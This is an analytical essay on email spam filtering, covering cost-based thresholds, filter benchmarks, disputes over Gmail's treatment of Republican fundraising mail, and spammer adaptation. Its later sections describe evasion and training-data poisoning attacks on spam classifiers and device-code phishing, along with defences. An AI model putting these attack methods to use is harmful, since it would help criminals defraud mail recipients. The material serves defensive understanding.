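Let F be the cost of a false positive, M the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that a message is spam. Refusing the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and accepting it has an expected cost of p × M. Refusing is therefore cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives this threshold by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. If 100 messages each have an 85 percent chance of being spam, accepting them all lets in about 85 spam messages. Refusing them all loses about 15 wanted messages, which is as bad as 135 misses, so the receiver should accept them.

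When misses do more harm than false positives, it can be right to refuse something that is probably harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the example of a bank that earns 2 percent on a legitimate card payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, because this may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, because the customer is annoyed. For a $1,000 payment, refusing a legitimate payment leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving it, and approving a fraudulent one leaves it $1,020 worse off than refusing it. The bank should refuse once the chance of fraud exceeds 3.8 percent. For a $10 payment, the threshold is about 40 percent.

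The harm from email errors varies in the same way. Cormack pointed out that a traveller will notice a missing electronic ticket and go looking for it, but won't know to look for a spouse's message to come home right away.

The formula also needs an accurate probability, which Bayesian filters rarely give because they double-count related words. But Elkan noted that these filters tend to rank messages in the right order, so an operator can instead test different thresholds on mail that people have already sorted and keep the one whose mistakes do the least total harm.

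### The same test with less information

A class rule applies this test to a whole group, using the group's base rate in place of *p*. Suppose a network sends 950 spam messages and 50 wanted ones, and blocking a wanted message does as much harm as letting through nine spam messages. The base rate of 95 percent is above the threshold of 90 percent, so the best class rule is to block the network. Blocking it does as much harm as letting through 450 spam messages, while accepting everything lets through 950.

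Now suppose the receiver also has a free filter that flags 98 percent of spam and 2 percent of wanted mail. It flags 931 spam messages and 1 wanted one, and leaves 19 spam messages and 49 wanted ones unflagged. If the receiver refuses only the flagged messages, the total cost falls from 450 to 28.

Free and reliable evidence cannot raise the lowest expected harm from mistakes. The evidence sorts the group's messages into piles, and the receiver can still treat every pile as the class rule would, with the same total harm as before. If a different decision would do less harm for some pile, the receiver can switch to it. Otherwise, the total stays the same.

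The same argument applies to group membership, which is also evidence and usually takes no effort to check. Ignoring it may lead a receiver to make worse mistakes. But it works better as one signal among several than as the sole basis for the decision. In the example, mail from the network starts with odds of 19 to 1 that it is spam, and the receiver refuses anything above 9 to 1, so a message gets through only if other evidence favours it by a little over 2 to 1. If the network sent equal amounts of spam and wanted mail, a message would get through without any other evidence in its favour.

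### When individual evidence isn't worth having

Gathering evidence about individuals often takes effort. The filter in the example avoided the equivalent of 422 misses on 1,000 messages, so it is worth running only if the burden of checking a message is less than about 0.42 of the harm of a miss. A program usually meets that condition, but a person reading every message might not.

Evidence can also arrive too late. Cormack observed that a delay of two seconds per message may be acceptable for one user or a server with 100 users, but not for a server with 100,000. Complaints are slower still, since they come only after some recipients have read the message. They help against a long advertising campaign but not against a single fraud that succeeds within minutes.

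Attackers can fake some evidence. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a phishing message that a criminal sent through Jira, a widely used system for handling customer requests. The message carried a valid signature from Atlassian, which makes Jira, and the fraudulent text was inside an otherwise normal notification. A signature like this is evidence against fraud only while fraudsters rarely have one. If the receiver gives it the same weight after criminals learn the trick, the signature makes its decisions worse. An allow-list is no safer here, because a company that uses Jira would probably have put Atlassian on it.

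Finally, gathering evidence can invade people's privacy. A content filter has to process private messages, and Cormack warned of privacy risks when filters share what they learn. A network block needs only the sender's IP address. A receiver may reasonably accept more errors to protect people's privacy, but F and M don't include that benefit unless somebody adds it.

### A worked comparison

In an illustrative case, a receiver gets 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 wanted ones. A filter lets through 50 spam messages and blocks 5 wanted ones. An allow-list lets through 5 spam messages, sent from the hijacked accounts of listed senders, and blocks 250 wanted messages from strangers.

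If a miss does M harm and a false positive does F, the filter's mistakes do 50M + 5F of harm and the allow-list's do 5M + 250F. The two totals are equal when 45M = 245F, so the allow-list does less harm only if a miss is more than about 5.4 times as harmful as a false positive.

The receiver can also combine the two by admitting listed senders and filtering everyone else. This lets in the 5 messages from hijacked accounts, but the only wanted messages the filter checks are the 250 from strangers. At the filter's usual error rates, the combined policy would miss about 55 spam messages and refuse an average of 0.25 wanted ones.

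| Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss | Filter | Allow-list | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 95 | 2,255 | 57 |
| 1 | 1 | 55 | 255 | 55 |
| 1 | 10 | 505 | 300 | 550 |
| 1 | 100 | 5,005 | 750 | 5,500 |

The combined policy is best when false positives are the worse mistake, as is usually assumed for ordinary mail. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) gives some idea of how much mail it could protect. One of the researchers had saved 1,182 wanted messages over three years, 564 of them from people who had already written at least five times. If he had added each of these people to his address book after their fifth message, nearly half of his wanted mail would have skipped the filter.

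The benefit may be smaller than it appears in the table, because messages from strangers are probably harder to classify than messages from regular correspondents. If all 5 of the filter's false positives came from strangers, admitting listed senders would not prevent any of them.

When missed spam does serious harm, the combined policy does worst because it accepts mail from hijacked accounts. A receiver can instead require senders to be on the list and their messages to pass the filter. This refuses about 255 wanted messages but stops nearly all the spam, if the filter can recognise fraud sent from a hijacked account.

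Receivers can also reduce the harm their mistakes do. If an allow-list holds strangers' mail for a few hours instead of refusing it, F measures the harm of a delay rather than of a lost message. For the allow-list to be the better choice, a miss then has to be only about 5.4 times as harmful as a delay. This makes Foster's quarantine, which he checked each morning, easier to defend than outright refusal.

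### When bad messages are rare

The worked example assumes that half the mail is spam. Many kinds of attack are much rarer, and the same filter then produces mostly false alarms. The table shows the results for a million messages if the filter still catches 99 percent of bad messages and flags 0.1 percent of wanted ones.

| Share of messages that are bad | Bad messages caught | Wanted messages flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
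|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 500 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 91% |

In the last row, a flagged message has only a 9 percent chance of being bad. Refusing it makes sense only if letting a bad message through does more than about ten times as much harm as refusing a good one. Otherwise the receiver can respond with something milder, such as a warning or a second check.

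Elkan worked out how to correct a filter's scores when the base rate of spam changes. If a filter trained on mail that was half spam gives a message a 90 percent chance of being spam, the correct chance in a mailbox with 10 percent spam is 50 percent.

Blocking a whole class of senders is even harder to justify when attacks are rare. Suppose 0.01 percent of all messages are bad, and one group's rate is ten times as high. Of every 1,000 messages that group sends, 999 are still harmless. Blocking the group is worthwhile only if letting one bad message through does more harm than blocking 999 harmless ones.

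### How published tests set the ratio

Androutsopoulos and colleagues based the ratio on what happens to a blocked message. If the filter deletes it, they counted a false positive as 999 misses. If the filter asks the sender to resend the message to a private address, they counted it as nine misses, or as one if the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work. They then divided the weighted total of errors without a filter by the weighted total with one, so a result below 1 means the filter does more harm than good. The table shows their best results on 1,099 messages.

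| Cost of a false positive, in misses | Bayesian filter | Keyword rules from Microsoft Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 2.01 |
| 9 | 2.83 | 1.40 |
| 999 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Both filters failed the last test because the collection held only 481 spam messages, so at a ratio of 999, deleting one wanted message was worse than letting in all the spam. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, reports a related test on 2,893 messages. One version of the Bayesian filter blocked no wanted mail and scored 2.86 at the same ratio. It was the only one of 14 versions that did better than no filter.

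Virus Bulletin, which regularly tests commercial filters, scores each one by subtracting a multiple of its false positive rate from the percentage of spam it catches. The multiple was three in *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) and had risen to five by *VBSpam comparative review September 2012* (2012). With a multiple of five, the filter in the worked example would score 98.5 and the allow-list 74.9.

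The multiple applies to error rates, so the penalty for a single mistake depends on the mix of mail. The June 2026 test that Răileanu and Luca reported used 97,781 spam messages but only 1,177 wanted ones, not counting a few newsletters. One false positive therefore lowered a product's score as much as about 410 misses. In an earlier round, Coro Email Security caught 99.758 percent of the spam, but four false positives brought its score down to 97.884 (Virus Bulletin, 2025). The pass mark in the June 2026 test was 98.

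Microsoft's *Why you need large data sets to measure yourself effectively* warned that a single chance error can distort a false positive rate based on fewer than 2,500 messages. Nine of the 11 products in the June 2026 test refused none of the 1,177 ordinary wanted messages, but they could still lose as many as one in 400. The tests also leave out some of the most damaging misses. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam for end-users* explains that they don't include targeted attacks, such as a fraudster posing as a company's chief executive.

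Other developers avoid a fixed ratio. According to the Apache *SpamAssassin score file*, the developers set the points for each test so that the program would wrongly flag about one wanted message in 2,500. Garcia and colleagues added 0.01 to each error rate, squared the false-positive figure and multiplied the results. By this measure, a filter that missed 63 percent of spam but blocked no wanted mail did slightly better than SpamAssassin, which missed 21 percent and blocked 0.7 percent. Many users would prefer SpamAssassin, particularly if they could search a quarantine folder for missing messages.

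### Who pays for the mistakes

These calculations add up everyone's losses, but the receiver who sets the rule doesn't bear them all. A stranger whose mail is refused may lose a sale or a job, and isn't the receiver's customer. The intended recipient also loses something but, as Serjantov and Clayton noted, rarely finds out.

Suppose refusing a legitimate message does nine times as much harm as accepting a spam message, but the mail provider bears only a ninth of the harm from refusing it. The provider will refuse messages that are more than 50 percent likely to be spam, instead of setting the threshold at 90 percent. Count the harm from accepting one spam message as one unit. If the provider then gets 100 messages that each have a 70 percent chance of being spam, it will refuse them all, because it expects to bear 30 units of harm from refusing them and 70 from accepting them. The total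 expected harm from refusing them is 270 units.

Providers don't suffer all the harm from the spam they miss either. A customer who falls for a fraud bears the loss, and a customer's infected computer may send spam to people elsewhere. A provider can therefore be too lenient with fraud and too strict with unknown senders at the same time. It is more likely to be too strict with ordinary advertising, since customers complain about the spam they see.

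## What happens when lawful senders are filtered as spam?

A shop whose newsletters land in spam folders can rarely tell how many sales it lost or whether its competitors fared better. American political campaigns can find out more easily because they send huge amounts of lawful mail, much of it unwelcome, while their opponents send similar mail at the same time. Republicans have complained for years that Gmail favours Democrats, and researchers have tested the claim.

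### The 2020 test

*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at North Carolina State University. The researchers created 102 email accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from 236 candidates for president, the Senate and the House. Between July and November 2020, the accounts received 318,108 messages. The researchers left 66 accounts untouched to see how each filter sorted mail without any information about the user.

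In the untouched accounts, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of the mail from right-wing candidates to spam, but 8.2 percent of the mail from left-wing ones. Outlook sent 75.4 percent of the right's mail to spam and 95.8 percent of the left's. Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for the left.

The two parties might have written different kinds of email, so the researchers compared similar messages. They used a statistical model to estimate, from a message's features, how likely it was to come from the party whose mail the service flagged more. They paired each of that party's messages with one from the other party that had nearly the same estimate, and discarded messages without a close match. One comparison used ten features, such as length, capital letters and the number of links. Six others used words typical of topics such as fundraising or policy issues. Gmail's gap stayed above 40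 points in all seven comparisons.

This makes it unlikely that wording or layout explains most of the gap. But the researchers matched the messages, not the senders, so their pairs could differ in complaint history, authentication and how the campaign had obtained its mailing list, all of which a behavioural filter looks at. They considered the sending servers but left them out because both parties mostly used large mailing companies that a filter would be unlikely to penalise. However, while both parties used Amazon and MailGun, only the right relied heavily on BlueHornet and Acoustic, and only the left on Blue State Digital and NGP VAN.

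### What users can change

Google told reporters that the study had neglected the user's past behaviour, the most important influence on its filter, according to Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022). But Iqbal and colleagues had tested this with the other 36 accounts. The table shows the Gmail results.

| What the researchers did | Left-wing mail in spam | Right-wing mail in spam | Gap in points |
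|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| Repeatedly moved all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 |
| Repeatedly moved all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3 |

Gmail users who moved the mail from spam to their inbox got nearly all of it afterward, while opening messages made almost no difference. According to Pixel Envy's *U.S. Consulting Firm Targeted Victory Likely Driver of Misguided Spam Filter Bias*, Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, complained that politicians had taken the findings out of context by ignoring how users could change the filtering. The filter's default behavior still matters. Iqbal and colleagues pointed out that people seldom open their spam folders, so an undecided voter is unlikely to correct the filter.

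### Why unequal rates don't settle the question

A spam filter that ignores the sender's political party can still flag one party's mail far more often than the other's. Suppose a filter flags 98 percent of unwanted mail and 2 percent of wanted mail, whoever sends it. If recipients don't want 65 percent of one party's messages and 7 percent of the other's, the filter would flag about 64 percent of the first party's mail and 9 percent of the second's. Those two flagging rates are close to Gmail's real figures, but the shares of unwanted mail are invented.

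Testing the filter for bias would require comparing how much wanted mail from each party it hides. The test accounts don't allow that comparison because no real people used them. A Republican campaign could argue that the accounts had signed up for every message, so every one in the spam folder was a mistake. Google could argue that people sign up for many things they later stop wanting. The study doesn't establish whether signing up is enough to count a message as wanted.

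If Gmail had merely responded to worse mail from Republicans, Outlook and Yahoo should have flagged more Republican mail too, unless they weigh the evidence differently or learn from different users. That may well be the explanation, but it would mean that a provider's choice of signals can favour a party without anybody intending it. Iqbal and colleagues saw no reason to suspect a deliberate attempt to influence voters, and suggested that the filters might have learned from some voters' spam reports.

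Later tests had mixed results. Phillips and Brandl, in *US Email Politics*, found a much smaller gap at Gmail in 2024. In March 2026 Inbox.GOP, a Republican project, reported that 64 percent of Democratic mail and 46 percent of Republican mail reached the inbox in a test of more than 12,000 emails, according to Townhall (2026), a conservative news site. The project's accounts opened and clicked on both parties' mail equally, which rules out the test user's own habits as the cause, but not differences in the senders' reputations with other recipients.

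Political campaigns of every kind have trouble reaching Gmail users' primary inboxes. In a test by The Markup (2020), Gmail sent about 11 percent of political mail to the primary inbox, half to the promotions folder and 40 percent to spam.

### The same email with a different link

The next dispute was over donation links. Republican campaigns collect most of their online donations through a platform called WinRed, and Democrats use one called ActBlue. In August 2025 the New York Post reported on a memo from Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with Republican clients. According to Townhall, the firm had sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. Gmail put a warning on the WinRed version and sent it to spam, while the ActBlue version went to the inbox.

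The firm's tests are better evidence of what triggered the filter than the 2020 study. The firm kept the text and the sender the same, so the link must have made the difference, assuming the firm, which is an interested party, reported its tests fairly. But the tests can't show why Gmail's filter treated the link as suspicious.

One likely reason is that SURBL, a blocklist of domains that appear in spam, had marked some of WinRed's domains as a risk. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, SURBL's chief executive, told Krebs on Security (2025) that emails with WinRed links kept arriving at its spam traps and that the content was irrelevant. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company with its own traps, counted nearly four times as many hits for WinRed as for ActBlue in the last week of July.

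A spam trap can't favour a party, and two separate networks of traps showed an imbalance in the same direction. However, the fourfold figure counts hits without adjusting for how much mail each side sent. Koli-Lõks also said that many of its traps use domains that were previously in use, so some addresses may once have belonged to real subscribers. Dijkxhoorn's evidence is harder to dismiss because many of SURBL's trap domains appear publicly only in domain registration records, so a campaign that mailed them had probably bought a list or used a harvested one.

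On 28 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Google's chief executive that partisan filtering might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. His letter relied on the Post's story. Google later reportedly stopped using SURBL's data. WinRed celebrated the outcome in *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down*, while emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* defended SURBL's listings as based on measurement. Google's change doesn't show that the listing was wrong, since a company threatened with investigation has reason to drop even an accurate data source.

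People who work in politics are often less partisan about the problem than the public argument suggests. The Republican newsletter *They Not Like US* conceded that "we ALSO abuse our lists", but insisted that inbox placement was also unfair. There are offenders among Democrats too. *hook and squeeze*, an August 2026 investigation, described consultants who bombard people with appeals for groups that spend a disproportionate share of the money on fundraising. It cited a 2024 CNN investigation that quoted a complaint from someone whose 93-year-old father was flooded with Democratic appeals.

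### How a shared score becomes a class rule

SURBL was judging conduct, as a behavioural filter should, but it was judging the combined conduct of many campaigns. WinRed processes donations for the whole party, so a campaign that mails only willing subscribers uses the same link domain as one that buys addresses.

Suppose 60 percent of the mail with one platform's links is spam, almost all of it from a few campaigns, compared with 15 percent for a rival platform. A careful campaign writes a fundraising email whose urgent wording multiplies the odds of spam by eight. With the first platform's link, the odds are 1.5 × 8, or 12 to 1, which is a 92 percent chance of spam. With the second platform's link, the odds are about 1.4 to 1, or a 59 percent chance. A filter with a 90 percent threshold would block the first version and deliver the second, as in Targeted Victory's test.

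For a careful campaign, a bad shared score works like a rule against a whole class of senders. Its mail is filtered because of other senders on the same platform, and nothing it does to its own mailing list will help much. A good shared score unfairly helps the platform's worst customers get their mail delivered.

Campaigns can partly avoid being filtered for other senders' behaviour if each uses its own link domain, a practice called white-labelling. Inbox.GOP demanded this in March 2026 after Gmail warned that a link in a Republican email led to a site that "has hosted phishing sites before", according to Townhall. The link ended at a WinRed page, but the request for email companies to change their links suggests that the link first passed through a domain shared by many of their customers. With separate domains, a filter could tell careful campaigns from careless ones, but a small new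 campaign would start with no record, and spammers could more easily discard a domain with a bad record.

WinRed argues instead that a shared platform lets Republicans act together and that fragmentation weakens them. This is probably true of bargaining with Google. But a platform that wants to keep one shared reputation has to police its customers. Dijkxhoorn said that when he described the likely causes to WinRed, it showed no interest and replied, as he recalled, "You are interfering with U.S. elections."

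### How much money did campaigns lose?

Republican candidates raised $737 million from Gmail users through WinRed in 2019 and 2020, according to Fox News' *Hunter Biden story suppression 'conspiracy' between Big Tech, media, Dems*. Republicans took the North Carolina study to show that only 32 percent of their mail got through, and estimated from this that they had missed another $1.5 billion.

This calculation assumes that people who never saw the appeals would have given as generously as those who did. It also treats every donor like an untouched test account, though real donors are more likely to have moved the mail they wanted out of spam. If Gmail had hidden only 5.3 percent of the mail, as it did in the accounts where everything was moved out of spam, the same method would give a loss of about $42 million. The actual loss could be anywhere between these figures, or below both if extra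 appeals mostly reach people who have already decided how much to give.

A 2026 paper by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated that 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million were lost. Aiden Buzzetti, who runs the advocacy group Bull Moose Project, used the rounded number in the headline of an opinion piece, *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*. The paper's figures average about $823 per donation, a lot for a form of fundraising that depends on small gifts.

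Any estimate of donations lost to filtering depends on an assumption about how much people would have given without it. Campaigns send a burst of appeals before the second-quarter reporting period ends on 30 June, so donations would normally fall in July even if every email arrived. A comparison with Democratic donations could correct for the calendar, but only if nothing else had changed for just one party, and donor fatigue may have. In a report reproduced by Election Law Blog, people familiar with Google's thinking blamed donor fatigue, along with stale and rented lists, for an 11 percent fall in WinRed's receipts in the second quarter of 2022. Republican strategists themselves blamed years of panicky appeals for the loss of small donors, according to Raw Story's *GOP insider admits they ‘beat the absolute hell’ out of donors* (2026).

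First-time donors are also hard to recognise. *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models* (2026), a statistical paper that used federal donation records, notes that the records have no permanent number for each donor. Its researchers had to match donors by name and postal code, so a donor who moved would look new. In their data, WinRed gifts appeared only above $200, which would hide a donor's earlier small gifts. An average of $823 would be less surprising in records like these.

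Even an accurate figure would measure only what the campaigns lost, and the donors kept the money they would have given. If recipients would have reported the hidden mail as spam, the campaigns lost those donations because the filter worked correctly.

### Charities, small firms and private servers

Senders not backed by a political party have the same problem and much less data. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Quarter of Nonprofit Emails End Up in Spam Folders, Study Finds* (2018) reported that 24 percent of charities' fundraising emails went to spam in 2017, at an average loss of $30,000. The figures come from EveryAction, which sells fundraising software. It estimated that each percentage point of mail sent to spam lost a charity $1,225.73 per 100,000 addresses. Multiplying that by 24 gives $29,418, so the average seems to rest on the same assumption as the Republicans' estimate, that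 an email sent to spam would have raised as much as one that reached the inbox.

Some of these losses are avoidable. One specialist told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that mail to large lists full of inactive addresses is delivered less reliably, and charities that removed such addresses found that more people saw their mail. A charity can clean up its own list, but it can't stop another customer of its mailing company from buying a list and spoiling the reputation of a server they both use. Small firms often have to share a server because one of their own would send too little mail to earn a good record.

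People who run their own mail servers face a similar risk from neighbours in the same range of IP addresses. No study appears to have measured how often a well-run private server loses mail for this reason. The nearest evidence is the overlap that Rossow and colleagues found between blocklists and an allow-list, but some of the addresses on both had sent spam. Filters that give more weight to domains and less to IP addresses should reduce the harm from neighbours, but only for senders who don't also share a domain.

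### Finding out and getting it corrected

A sender has to know about a mistake before contesting it. A sender whose message is refused by a server gets an error notice, often with a code for the fault, but gets no notice if the provider accepts the message and puts it in the spam folder. *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026) describes Gmail's recent move to outright rejection as a harsher penalty, but an honest sender with a broken setting also learns more from a rejection than from being sent to spam.

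Reputation dashboards used to fill part of the gap. But Google removed its ratings of IP addresses and domains from Postmaster Tools in September 2025, according to the newsletter Email Chaos (2026). If so, senders can still see their complaint rate and technical faults, but not how Google rates them overall.

Recipients can correct mistakes at some providers, but only if they find the message first. In the 2020 test, moving mail out of the spam folder nearly eliminated the problem at Gmail, but at Outlook it reduced the share of mail in spam by only 5 percentage points for senders on the left and 8.3 for those on the right.

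Publicity sometimes gets a filtering mistake fixed faster than any formal appeal. In February 2019 a programmer, nh2 (2019), posted evidence that Gmail was sending genuine PayPal security notices to spam. A member of Google's security team responded within hours, and the next day Google said it was at fault and had made a temporary fix for PayPal. Seven weeks later Gmail sent a notice from Stripe, another payment company, to spam. A small business, such as a bakery, probably wouldn't attract that much attention with the same complaint.

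Lawful senders whose mail is filtered as spam have little legal recourse. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026) reported that in January 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a Republican National Committee lawsuit against Google. The court ruled that Google isn't a "common carrier" under California law, as an airline or taxi service is. Complaints to the Federal Election Commission also failed. Political committees can now apply to Google's Verified Sender Program, but charities and shops can't.

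Buzzetti's best argument doesn't depend on the donation figure. He argues that even if the filters were reacting to senders' behaviour, four mailbox providers decide whether a donation link reaches a supporter, with almost no accountability. Public blocklists are easier to challenge. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper that compares earlier fights over online gatekeepers, describes how operators once argued in public forums and courts about who could list a sender and how the sender could respond. Large providers' own classifiers have since displaced many of those lists. WinRed could identify SURBL, write to its chief executive and get an answer. If Google has replaced SURBL's data with a private score, the next sender with a bad link domain may not know whom to ask.

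### How much should a filter explain?

Google has long declined to describe Gmail's signals in detail, saying that spammers would exploit them. That danger is real, but it depends on the signal. Telling senders that their DKIM signature failed is harmless, because a spammer who fixes the signature only makes his mail easier to trace. But if spammers learn which words raised their content score, they can replace those words and send the same offer again.

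Spam traps are the hardest case. If SURBL had given WinRed the trap addresses, campaigns could have deleted them, removing the evidence, and kept mailing the rest of a bought list. But SURBL can tell WinRed roughly when the traps were hit and by which campaign's mail, so WinRed can investigate where that campaign got its addresses. This gives an honest sender enough information to act on without revealing much that would help a dishonest one avoid the traps.

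An outside auditor could examine what a provider can't safely publish. Iqbal and colleagues urged providers to audit their own filters for sender characteristics that put one side at a disadvantage. Google could compare how often users move each political party's mail out of spam with how often they report it from the inbox. The first figure would understate the filter's mistakes, because most people never look in the spam folder. The auditor could correct for this by asking a random sample of consenting users about messages the filter had hidden. The same method would also work for mail from small firms, charities and people who write in Bangla.

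## How do spammers adapt, and does filtering stop them?

Google keeps most of Gmail's signals secret because spammers would change their mail to avoid them. Spammers still adapt by noticing which messages get through. Each new filter makes some kinds of spam unprofitable, and spammers move to the kinds that still make money. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) recalled that he and other filter developers had expected Bayesian filters to end this contest because the filters learn from new mail. He thought it had instead gone back to being "a cat and mouse game".

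### Disguising the words

Spammers first broke up telltale words with stray punctuation. This makes the sales pitch harder to read, and the odd spelling itself soon becomes a sign of spam, since nobody else uses it. Adding innocent words works better. The drug advertisement in the earlier Bayesian example had odds of about 470 to 1 of being spam, and Graham's filter blocked anything above 9 to 1. Each word like "invoice" divides the odds by four, so adding three such words lowers them to about 7 to 1 and the advertisement gets through.

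Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described this as a game in which each side has costs. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that satisfies:

total reduction in log odds ≥ log odds of the message − log odds of the threshold

A spammer changes a message only if he gains more from getting it through than he loses by changing it. In the example, the message has log odds of 6.15 and the threshold is 2.20, so he has to lower the log odds by 3.95. Each added word like "invoice" lowers them by 1.39, so three are enough. If each word loses him 1 unit and a delivered message gains him 20, he will add three words, but he won't disguise a message that needs 25.

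The filter can exploit the spammer's tendency to change a message as little as possible. Each change takes effort, so he stops as soon as the message passes, and disguised spam tends to score just below the threshold for spam. For each message that looks wanted, the improved filter works out which spam messages a spammer could have turned into it with little effort. It then adds the probabilities of those messages to the probability that this one is spam.

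Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when blocking a wanted message counted as ten times as bad as missing spam.

| What the spammer did | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not reported |
| Added up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
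| Added up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Padding defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the improved filter undid the damage without blocking any wanted mail. Synonyms were harder to counter, although using them may also weaken the spammer's pitch.

These results come close to a best case for the filter, because each side knows the other's costs and the spammer behaves exactly as the filter predicts. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn about a filter by testing it. Even in Dalvi and colleagues' game, the contest over padding never settled. Once spammers used an innocent word heavily, it became evidence of spam, so they dropped it and returned to it when it looked innocent again.

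### Corrupting what the filter learns

Spammers can also attack the examples a filter learns from. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 study by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, tested this on SpamBayes, a free filter that uses a refined version of Graham's method. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam.

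The researchers used a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When attack messages made up 1 percent of the set, the filter marked 36 percent of wanted mail as spam. At that point most people would switch the filter off, which would let in all the spammer's other mail.

The attack needs few messages, but the amount of text is conspicuous because each message can contain some 90,000 different words. When attack messages made up 2 percent of the total, they contained more than six times as much text as all the genuine mail and spam together. The attack is also easier against one office than against a large provider, because an attacker would have to get about a million messages into a training set of 100 million to supply 1 percent of it.

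Nelson and colleagues found a defence that worked well in a small test. Before adding a message to the training set, the filter trains on a small sample with and without that message and checks whether the message makes its decisions worse. The defence identified every message from the vocabulary attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

The defence failed against a narrower attack. A contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and likely phrases. In a test with 300 such messages and a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30 percent of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it in 60 percent of cases. The defence didn't detect the attack because it harms only a message that hasn't arrived yet. A provider can reduce this danger by giving little weight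 to reports from unproven users, as Zheleva and colleagues proposed, but that doesn't help a company that trains its own filter on all the mail it receives.

### Spreading the mail thinly

A spammer with thousands of infected computers can send so little from each one that none builds up a record. Most of the addresses that sent mail to Ramachandran and Feamster's spam trap followed this pattern. The spammer has to infect or rent the computers, but losing one hardly matters.

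Receivers responded with defences that don't depend on an address's history. Spamhaus's Policy Blocklist stops home computers from delivering mail directly, whether or not they are infected. Gmail's requirement that every sender pass SPF or DKIM also hinders infected computers, which can't easily pass either check without a mail account or a domain. Receivers can also recognise a campaign by comparing messages from different senders.

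Spammers now vary the messages as well. The security company Cofense found that 76 percent of phishing attacks used a link unique to that attack, according to TechNadu's *AI-Powered Phishing Accelerated to One Attack Every 19 Seconds in 2025*. A blocklist of exact links does little to stop these attacks. But a domain costs more than a link, so many different links may still lead to the same few domains.

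### Hijacking a good reputation

A stolen account helps a spammer get past filters. Its mail passes authentication, its domain has a good record, and the owner's contacts may have put it on their allow-lists. APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, found in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) that accounts for webmail and online software were the most attacked category of target that quarter. Their share of attacks had risen from 20 to 29.1 percent in three months.

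Attackers have also found ways around the extra login checks that protect these accounts. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts to log in on his own device and gets a short code from the service. He then persuades the victim to enter the code on the service's real login page, which approves the attacker's device. The security company Huntress saw 1,380 percent more of these attacks in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026).

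Stealing an account takes effort, and the thief may not keep it for long. If he sends 50,000 advertisements from it, the sudden increase in volume reveals the theft, and the provider can suspend the account and return it to its owner. Behavioural filters are much less effective against a thief who reads the owner's mail for a week and then writes to one customer about an unpaid bill. That customer is safer if it phones the supplier on a number it already has before changing any bank details.

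Opening a free account is easier still. Baker and Cartier (2026) noted in *Phishing Trends Report* that in 2025, gmail.com was the sender's domain in 20 percent of malicious emails studied by Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing. Most receivers can't refuse all mail from Gmail, so they depend on Google to judge its own customers.

### How much spam does AI write?

Language models have made it very easy to reword a message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that by April 2025 AI was writing 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment. The figures come from a study by Barracuda, an email security company, and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. Spammers seemed to use AI mainly to improve their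 English and to produce many versions of the same message. Their tactics had changed little, and AI-written messages conveyed about as much urgency as the others.

The researchers trained programs to recognise AI-written text and ran them on unwanted mail from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they treated anything the programs flagged in that older mail as a false positive. This is a sensible way to measure the false positive rate, but Barracuda's account doesn't give the figure.

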